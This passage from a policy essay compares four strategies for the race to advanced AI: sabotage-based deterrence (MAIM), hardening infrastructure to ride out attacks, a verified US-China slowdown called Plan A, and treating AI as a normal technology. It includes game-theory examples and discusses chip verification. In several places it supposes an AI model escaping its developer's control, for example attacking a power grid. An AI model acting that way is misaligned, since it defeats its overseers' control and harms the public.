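3. Open cyberattacks hit the cooling systems of data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and says in an appendix that it does not advocate attacks. In its view, MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, because AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect. It therefore recommends that governments recognise the standoff and keep it stable, much as the superpowers did in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defences. Each government should make clear which actions would bring which response, and build the cyber tools to carry it out. Data centres should stand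 far from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people. States should also agree how to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services.

MAIM does not deter terrorists, because they have no large data centres to threaten. The second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track nuclear materials, guard model weights against theft, and require safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. The third part, competitiveness, is about keeping a country strong while the standoff lasts. Because the United States relies on Taiwan for its best chips, the strategy calls for making more of them at home in case China invades Taiwan. It also calls for secure supplies of drones and for laws that settle how AI agents may act. Like the race strategy,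 it includes export controls, but their main purpose here is to keep dangerous capabilities from rogue actors.

### Whether the threat would work

For MAIM to deter anyone, a state must be able to see a rival's project and damage it. The rival must believe the attack would come and expect to be better off holding back.

Large data centres are fairly easy to spot because they show up on satellite images and draw as much electricity as a city. But a data centre looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or automating AI research, and the decisive advance might be a better algorithm, which would not appear on satellite images. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. *Crucial Considerations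 in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a more hopeful view of the timing. If the advance to superintelligence takes months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, and a sudden jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

Steady progress gives a rival more time, but it also means that no single month's advance looks worth a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone. MAIM would then need much of the same machinery as verified limits on AI, though Hendrycks and his co-authors had hoped to avoid lengthy treaty negotiations.

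An attack's value as a deterrent depends on how much damage it does and how long the damage lasts. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer that an attacker need only disable the leading project, which is very hard to protect. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. This is a good answer if one enormous site does most of the computing, but it is weaker once a developer can spread the work across many sites. Engineers also save copies of a model throughout training, so a corrupted run may set them back only weeks, whereas a destroyed site could set them back a year or more. Once a finished model exists in several places,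 destroying the data centre that made it achieves little.

The low rungs of the escalation ladder are meant to make the threat believable. Few leaders would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over a training run, but many might order a hack they could deny. Yet deterrence requires the rival to know why its project failed, which is difficult to achieve while keeping the attack deniable. If hackers secretly spoil a training run, the engineers may blame a software bug and start again. If the attacker takes credit, it loses its protection against retaliation.

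Waiting is also dangerous. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to block the strike. The rival therefore has to act early, when its evidence is poorest. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

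Game theory gives some support to MAIM's account of what states would do, but less to the claim that the result would be peaceful. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, the outcome to which each side's best choices lead. Adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes to the model made the instability worse. Cooperation became possible when the model included shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. But if states constantly sabotage each other, the threat of sabotage has failed to deter them. The sabotage might still delay superintelligence, which MAIM's proponents would count as a benefit, but it would involve repeated attacks between nuclear powers.

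A state also has to gain something by holding back. MAIM would let it go on using AI for commerce and ordinary defence, so it would give up only the bid for dominance, provided it trusts its rival to show the same restraint. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that repeatedly choose whether to comply with a restraint arrangement, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. A state is partly deterred from causing a catastrophe that it expects to suffer too. That fear doesn't stop it from cheating to reach AGI first, and once AGI seems near, little time remains to punish cheating. At that point, only rewards and penalties that take effect after AGI arrives may still work. These face the commitment problem, because the winning state would have to honour them.

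The comparison with the Cold War supports MAIM less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, each side's cities were exposed but its retaliatory weapons were safe, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, the source of power itself is exposed, and a state gains by striking before its rival finishes. Mazarr concludes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the nuclear standoff. The superpowers did deliberately keep themselves vulnerable, as MAIM's proponents say. But nuclear retaliation answers an unmistakable attack that has already happened, whereas a state under MAIM would have to attack because of something it thinks is about to happen. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* accepts the case against a Manhattan Project but is less confident that the proposed standoff would be as stable as the nuclear one.

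### What riding it out would involve

In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it before responding, rather than firing at the first radar warning. A country whose forces can survive a first strike has time to check whether the warning is real. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and want the United States to have the same kind of time during the transition to AGI.

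Mueller and Frelinger use the term AGI loosely. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller describes it as AI far ahead of today's, at least as good as humans at a fairly wide range of functions and able to improve itself with little human involvement. He adds that most of the argument doesn't depend on the definition. He objects to the belief that whoever crosses some threshold first will inevitably dominate the world. Frelinger thinks that belief makes governments unpredictable, because they act on fears about a future that nobody can observe.

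The first set of measures would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, covering the data centres, power supplies, networks and staff the country needs to keep developing and using AI. Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), had already described the general method, which is to harden the infrastructure, conceal the most important facilities, and make sure that work can continue after an attack. Mazarr's list for a similar strategy adds dispersal, redundancy and active defence against hackers and missiles.

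A simple calculation shows why the measures belong together. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling any site it targets. A country with all its AI work at one site then has a 90% chance of losing everything. Splitting the work among four sites that the attacker must hit separately reduces the chance of total loss to about 66%, but the country still loses 90% of its capacity on average. If it also hardens each site so that an attack succeeds only half the time, the chance of total loss falls to about 6% and the average loss to 50%. An attacker who expects that result has much less reason to try. In practice, the sites may share a weakness, such as the same software, that would let one cyberattack disable all four.

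The second set of measures deals with capabilities an enemy acquires suddenly. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways to counter AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolve, before an adversary can use them for aggression. Nobody knows what those capabilities will be, so much of the preparation has to be general. If a rival's AI found hundreds of unknown flaws in military software, the armed forces would need to repair their systems within days and communicate by other means until the repairs were done. If the AI found a new way to control drone swarms, they would need factories that could switch quickly to making a new defence. Survivable nuclear forces would back up all of these measures.

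Rideout is based on doubt that the first state to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, so it doesn't aim at winning. The United States can still try to lead, but it should be able to survive being second for a while. Because the strategy doesn't ask American companies to slow down, it needs no treaty, no inspections in China and no agreement on where the danger begins. Washington could start alone, and protection against Chinese sabotage would also help against criminals or a model that escaped its developer's control.

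In the bargaining model, resilience makes war less attractive to both sides. A country that can cope with a rival's AGI expects to lose less bargaining power when the rival gets it, so it has less reason to attack first. The rival also gains less by attacking a country it can't cripple.

### Where resilience could fail

Rideout does much less to reduce China's fear of American AGI. If American data centres become impossible to disable, China loses a way to stop an American bid for dominance, so its planners may be tempted to disable them while the protection is still being built. This is another expected loss of power, and the same formula applies. Mueller's chapter also discusses averting attacks by threatening retaliation or by reassuring the rival through transparency or shared technology, and either could help. Threatening retaliation works poorly when the victim can't identify the attacker.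 To provide reassurance, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

Mazarr calls his own version "Resilient Equilibrium". Besides reassurance and resilience, it includes better intelligence on foreign AI programmes and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, often with years between a discovery and its practical use. On that view, the main danger is a growing series of separate incidents, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid, and resilience is the right response to most of them. He concedes that this assessment could change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

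An intelligence explosion could be such a threshold. Armed forces can ride out a new weapon if they have time to study it and build a defence. If a rival's systems improved 64-fold in six months, as in the earlier illustration of a race, each defence might be obsolete before the factory delivered it. The rival would still need time to turn software into working weapons. This would give the defender some relief, but much less in cyberspace than in shipbuilding. Rideout is therefore most convincing where physical constraints limit how fast an attacker can use its AI.

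The strategy doesn't change the pace of AI development, so it also does little about the temptation to cut testing in a close race. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, shares that worry in the same volume as Mueller. He thinks a country could protect all its data centres and still suffer a catastrophe that began inside one of them. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, sees more danger in a long period before AGI when no government knows what its rivals have, and thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Neither would object to backup power or better cyber defences, but they would disagree about whether a government with these protections should then press ahead.

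A government can't fully adopt both MAIM and Rideout, since MAIM relies on leaving data centres exposed and Rideout on protecting them. The conflict extends to secrecy. Stronger security around model weights keeps them from terrorists, as MAIM's nonproliferation measures require, but it also shuts out the foreign spies who are supposed to assure a rival that no attack is necessary. Misjudging a rival's progress is less dangerous under Rideout, because the government would only waste money on concrete and spare transformers, while under MAIM the same mistake could start a war.

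Cost is still an obstacle. Private companies own most American data centres, and spare capacity in a safer place earns them little unless there is an attack. They have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, but fewer to prepare for a missile strike or sustained sabotage by a foreign state. If the government wants that protection, it will have to require it by law or pay for it.

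## The case for slowing down by agreement

The third strategy is to postpone AGI jointly with rivals, whereas hardened data centres and backup power can only help a country survive its arrival. Supporters argue that a race leaves people too little time to learn how to control AI systems more capable than themselves, to rebuild institutions such as tax systems and courts, and to negotiate with governments they don't trust. A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, so supporters see gaining that time by agreement as a government's first task.

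Delay only helps if people use it well. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team behind the most detailed proposal of this kind, argues that ten years of delay is not necessarily better than five. It puts more weight on how much useful safety work gets done and on the "safety tax" developers can accept, meaning the extra expense and slowness of making a system safer. A company with a competitor two months behind can accept very little of either.

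### The race as a formal game

Two countries may race even though both would be better off holding back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, use game theory to work out when this happens. In their model, each country chooses between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Neither knows the other's choice, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

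- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets there first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- *c* is the cost of the catastrophic risks that acceleration brings, such as loss of control or war between great powers. Both countries bear it if either accelerates.

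When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and pays c. If its rival is already accelerating, it will pay c whatever it does, and holding back only lowers its chance of being first. Accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does when:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

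In an invented example where A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, accelerating alone gains 0.3 × 60 = 18 points before accounting for the risk. The table shows the payoffs for a small risk and a large one.

| What the countries do | Risk costs 10 | Risk costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 78 for that country, 42 for the other | 58 for that country, 22 for the other |
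| Both accelerate | 60 each | 40 each |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (78 against 70) or accelerates (60 against 42). So both accelerate and get 60 each, when both would have got 70 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, each country does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (70 against 58), and by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate (40 against 22). This is a coordination game, and the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back.

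With the same numbers, the trust a country needs depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is set at 30 points, a country that holds back gains 12 points if its rival does too and loses 18 if it doesn't. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. Inspections can provide that confidence. When the risk is set at 10 points, however, a country does better by not holding back even if it is certain that its rival will, so an agreement would also need rewards or penalties to change the payoffs.

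Time matters as well. In a second version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the return when both hold back, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If countries stick to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when:

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < C − F

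In the low-risk example, the part in square brackets is 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a country needs to gain only about 0.9 points a year more from holding back than from accelerating. Trade sanctions on a country that cheats might create that gap. If the chance is 50%, the gap needs to be 8 points a year. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant.

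Abraham and colleagues make the large simplifying assumption that both countries start level and judge the risks alike. If the United States would instead win an all-out race 90% of the time, then with the same payoffs the race is worth 94 − c to the United States and 46 − c to China, where c is the amount the risk subtracts from each country's payoff. A deal that makes them equal is worth 70 to each. China should accept that deal whatever the risk, but the United States should accept it only if c is more than 24. An American lead therefore makes China more willing to sign and the United States less willing.

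### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out such a deal, which its six authors call Plan A. They wrote it as a year-by-year scenario in which the policies are recommendations and the effects are predictions. Without the deal, companies in the scenario would have built superintelligence in 2030. With it, they build superintelligence in 2040. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* and *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, describe the main steps:

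1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop training new models, although companies can keep running the ones they have. By 2030 most other countries have joined.
2. Inspectors from both countries watch the few companies that design and make advanced chips. They trace existing chips through sales records, and the owners move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.
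3. Companies make their AI research public, which lets dozens of firms around the world catch up with the frontier.
4. From the early 2030s companies train stronger models, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers use these systems, inside heavily guarded data centres, to work out how to make AI reliably honest and safe.
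6. Around 2040, if researchers can verify that safety, the governments relax the limits and development proceeds to superintelligence.

The third and most radical step is total research transparency. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Governments could then find out which work was dangerous and agree to ban it. Another aim is to prevent a single company from owning the only superintelligence. The fear is that, even if the company kept control of it, a handful of people would have the means to take over the world.

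To deter cheating, each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". This resembles the threats of sabotage behind MAIM, except that both countries agree to make themselves vulnerable. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, next to China, and their chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep working. Chinese data centres would be in Canada.

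### What Plan A depends on

AI Futures Project and *Introducing Plan A* are open about many of the assumptions:

- Companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and people would lose control of superintelligence built in a race.
- The winner of the race would not have much of a lead and would not slow down on its own.
- American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it pays.
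- China agrees because it shares the fear of losing control, and because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.
- Inspectors can find 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The assumption about American leaders is a storytelling device, and the group doesn't expect it to come true. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that the group gives Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. Low odds are a weak objection to a recommendation, since a president who adopted the plan would raise them. The timetable is a bigger problem, because the group's own November forecast gives a substantial chance that AI that outperforms experts will arrive before 2028, in which case a deal signed in 2029 could come too late.

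An agreement also has to last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the US-Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons held for decades before they collapsed, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years. Chips and algorithms would keep improving under an agreement, until someone could train a dangerous model on a university department's hardware. Plan A is therefore meant to finish within a decade or two. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a breakdown of the deal is a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project.

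A deal that fails halfway could leave the world in more danger than no deal. Forethought compares the compute that countries build up during the slowdown to dry tinder, because once the limits ended, automated researchers could use all those chips at once, making an intelligence explosion faster than it would have been without a deal. Someone who thinks the race will almost certainly end in extinction has little to lose if a deal fails, but someone who puts that risk at 10%, and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, should worry that a failed deal would remove the shortage.

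Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to limit the danger if the deal breaks, because each side could immediately shut down the other's chips. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres would be "valuable economic hostages", inviting seizure, sabotage or destruction in a false alarm. He adds that Mongolia and Canada are sovereign countries with their own interests. Withholding a chip's permission to run is at least safer than bombing it, since a government that acted on a false alarm could restore permission the next day. But a country planning to break the deal would first try to secretly remove the locks that make its chips depend on that permission.

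### How governments could verify limits

Most ways of checking an agreement start with the chip supply, the same bottleneck that export controls exploit. Inspectors at the factories can count new chips and track them to licensed data centres. Most older chips sit in very large sites that are hard to hide. A count can still miss smuggled chips or the output of an undeclared factory. Phones and home computers are a smaller worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all such devices in the world, which no government could enlist secretly. The danger would grow if production of consumer hardware surged.

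A government that hid 1.5% of its chips would have far less computing power than the licensed developers. The estimate that it would need more than a decade assumes that computing power is the main limit on progress. Public research weakens this assumption, because the secret project could copy every better algorithm. Companies could give it less to copy by relying on extra chips for progress instead of new algorithms, but that would add to the stock of chips that could fuel rapid progress later.

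Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and check the power supply and the cables leading out of the building. To find out what the chips are computing, inspectors need records of each computing job, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and a way to re-run some jobs and compare the results. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that suitable monitoring technology will take one or two years to prepare.

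Re-running jobs catches large violations more easily than small ones. An inspector who repeats a random 1% of jobs has a 1% chance of catching a single forbidden job, but a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. A months-long training run would be hard to hide from these checks. A few small experiments that led to a much better algorithm could easily escape them, and so could using a permitted model for AI research instead of answering customers' questions.

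An undeclared site filled with smuggled chips would escape the count, the inspections and the workload checks. Only intelligence agencies or an informant would be likely to find it. Satellites can spot construction and heat, and spies can intercept messages, but a small site gives them little to detect. Informants may take years to come forward. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, and Western governments understood the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention, which Abraham and colleagues cite as an example of rivals showing restraint over a shared danger, had no inspection system.

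Plan A expresses the hope that AI will eventually make cheating harder, for example through reliable lie detection. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, points out that such tools will be weak when the deal has to start and strong only later. The first few years would therefore be the easiest time to cheat, but a cheater would have gained little by then if a secret project really needs a decade.

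### Lost benefits and the power of the enforcers

Every year of delay could also postpone new medicines and higher incomes. Supporters reply that Plan A limits the most capable systems, not the use of AI. In the scenario, AI does about 85% of all work by 2035 and the economy grows by around 100% a year. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that even today's models could support years of growth if there were enough data centres to run them. The supporters' reply is a good one for anyone who accepts the scenario's forecasts, but if AI at the level of human experts would produce only ordinary growth, people would give up much more by waiting for superintelligence.

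Delay is also dangerous, because the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic continues while researchers make AI safer, and advanced AI might reduce that risk. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that waiting could eventually do more harm than good, and puts the reasonable limit at decades rather than centuries.

Another objection is that the agreement would give its enforcers, the United States and China, too much power over other countries. Together they would control nearly all the world's advanced chips, and could refuse them to any country that displeased them both. Other governments would get some data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but no real vote. The paper replies that a race could leave one company or one leader in charge, while public research and dozens of developers would spread power more widely. This is persuasive about companies, but less so for a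 country without chips, which could read all the research and still be unable to use it.

The objection grows stronger at the end of the plan, when governments give AI the final say over nuclear weapons so that no leader can misuse them. If the researchers were wrong about the AI's safety, people might be unable to take that power back.

### Milder proposals and the US-China talks

Other proposals from 2026 are much more modest. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence that companies are moving towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up AI progress. If pacing became necessary, they would have governments define the point at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks.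 Past that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to the spread of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, so for now they recommend preparations, including faster work on verification technology and diplomacy that keeps cooperation possible. They also want to extend the American lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power.

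In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace is harder, because a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have done the same.

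The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but not yet on limiting it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. At the summit, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for AI-related incidents. If an escaped model attacked a power grid, for example, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel. The two sides had also not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

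*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or produced anything.

President Trump ruled out a slowdown as soon as the summit ended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said the United States led by a year or more, and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind.

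## The case for planning for gradual change

Supporters of the fourth strategy argue that however capable AI becomes, it will change society only as fast as organisations, laws and infrastructure change. They therefore see no need for a treaty to slow AI down. If they are right, governments can adapt existing institutions as the effects appear, as they did with electricity and the internet.

### Brakes at every stage

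The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a new method, such as the large language model; its application in a product; a person's or firm's decision to adopt the product; and diffusion, in which use spreads while organisations and laws change to accommodate it.

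The invention of new AI methods faces the weakest limits on its speed. Researchers can run short of computing power, and they tend to crowd around popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect most benefits and risks to come from using AI.

Turning a method into a dependable product takes longer. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and within hours it played better than any human. Developers of self-driving cars also relied on trial and error, but they had to do it on real roads, where mistakes can kill, and it took more than two decades. Other work depends on knowledge that organisations never write down, so developers may have to learn it one organisation at a time. Benchmarks capture little of this difficulty. GPT-4 reportedly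 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which tests recall of the law far more than the judgement a lawyer needs to prepare a filing.

Adoption of AI is slowest where errors are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. After such failures, hospitals and regulators have good reason to move slowly. People also change their habits slowly where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

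Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI would suddenly make workers unnecessary. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other tasks. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying, monitoring and checking AI's work, much as factory workers now supervise machines. Their forecast assumes that people can learn the new tasks before AI does.

### The harm in planning for superintelligence

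Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments preparing for imminent superintelligence will impose drastic controls that do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They developed the point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 as a reply to the journalist Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had accepted that AI would affect the economy slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary restrictions on companies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first.

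They object mainly to nonproliferation of dangerous AI capabilities. Governments could enforce nuclear nonproliferation, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Supporters of Plan A would point to advanced chips as a bottleneck, but chips limit who can train a frontier model far more than who can copy a finished one.

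To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually research papers and researchers' travel. Enforcing these restrictions through licences would favour the few companies able to obtain them, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider concentrated power a bigger problem than accidents. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions would fail, and the schools, hospitals and power grids that relied on them for protection would be unprepared.

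They do accept limited delays that give defenders time. The value of a few months depends on the threat. Engineers can fix security flaws in a browser in that time, but health services could hardly develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population. The two authors would instead stop biological attacks at later steps, for example by screening orders at synthetic-biology suppliers, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

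They have not changed their conclusion in response to newer models, but they now state its main condition more openly. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. The obvious candidate for a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, but he said he was not very worried about it. *At a glance*, an index of the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, lists an August 2026 essay arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In case studies on that question, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found that agents could do all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the original researchers rejected both results.

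Other evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The figures from OpenAI and Google, where AI reliably completes only tasks of a few minutes, fit the gap between capability and reliability that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that a discontinuity is at least possible. A government that adopts Narayanan and Kapoor's framework therefore still has to watch for a discontinuity that would make it inapplicable.

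### Ding's history of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related argument about power between states. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* draws on three industrial revolutions to argue that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. In one example, summarised by the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's early lead in steam power gave way to American and German dominance. A general-purpose technology is one that can improve most industries. Ding told the US think tank EIG (2024) that AI and electricity qualify but electric vehicles don't, because their only use is transport.

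Electricity shows why spreading a technology is difficult. According to Paul David's historical analysis, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Each industry had to find out for itself, by experiment, what worked.

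The car industry had a similar problem. French and German engineers gave Europe an early lead, but European cars found only a niche market. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* notes that companies like Daimler built less than one vehicle per worker and that there were few suitable roads.

Suppose one country gets a new technology five years before its rival, but only another 2% of its firms adopt it each year, while the rival manages 5%. The rival overtakes it about eight years after the first country started. By year 20, 75% of the rival's firms use the technology, against 40% of the first country's. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that US national security circles are wrong to expect a sprint to AGI that will be over in a few years, and should prepare for an "AI diffusion marathon".

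The same example shows where his argument could fail. The inventor is ahead for the first eight years, and if AGI let it do something irreversible in that time, the rival's faster adoption would come too late. Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample, and none of them involved a technology that could do most cognitive work. Unlike electricity, a sufficiently capable AI might itself redesign a factory, write the software that connects the machines and train the staff. A new company built around AI would also have no old habits to change.

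AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims of the "normal technology" thesis, starting with slow diffusion. *AI is not normal technology*, another critique, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Some delays would remain even with very capable AI. A drug trial has to wait until patients recover or fall ill, and judges and voters can refuse to hurry. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument offers little reassurance to a government that fears a rival's army.

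### Skills, competition and public services

Diffusion depends on people who can put AI to use in, say, a midsize civil engineering company in Alabama. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that this takes very different skills from inventing new models, and that frontier researchers are unlikely to want to do it. The United States has more than 1,000 public community colleges that could teach these skills. Issues in Science and Technology's *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce* describes how Miami Dade College built one of the first undergraduate degrees in applied AI and helped set up a national consortium so that other colleges could copy it. The country also has libraries, small-business centres and an advisory service for farmers and rural communities. According to NSF's *AI Ready America Workshop Report*, participants thought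 these networks could spread AI nationwide but found them short of staff, training and money.

Public agencies can adopt AI, and officials who use it every day learn where it fails. The sepsis tool shows why agencies should adopt it carefully. A tax office could run a new system alongside the old one for a year, compare their decisions, and keep enough trained staff to return to the old system if necessary.

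Competition can lead companies to neglect safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary regulation can prevent this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most cautious of the main developers, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This remedy works when the first accidents are small enough to learn from, but it would do much less against a single catastrophe that ruined the company and everyone around it.

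### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds the risk of accidents to Ding's marathon argument. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures interact in unforeseen ways, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices. AI agents make such systems faster and less predictable. A country should therefore aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social unrest.

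Jackson describes four scenarios in which AI brings large benefits but causes different amounts of damage. For the middle two, he shows how a country that gets advanced AI late, but keeps the damage 5% lower, can overtake the leader. The table applies the same reasoning to all four scenarios, using invented figures. Each country gains 100 points a year from AI before the damage is subtracted, and the second country starts five years after the leader.

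| Scenario | Leader's yearly cost | Leader's net result per year | Runner-up's net result per year | When the runner-up's total overtakes the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional small accidents | 10 | +90 | +90.5 | After 905 years |
| Larger or more frequent accidents | 95 | +5 | +9.75 | After about 10 years |
| Damage slightly exceeds benefits | 102 | −2 | +3.1 | Ahead from the start |
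| Damage far exceeds benefits | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Ahead from the start, but also losing |

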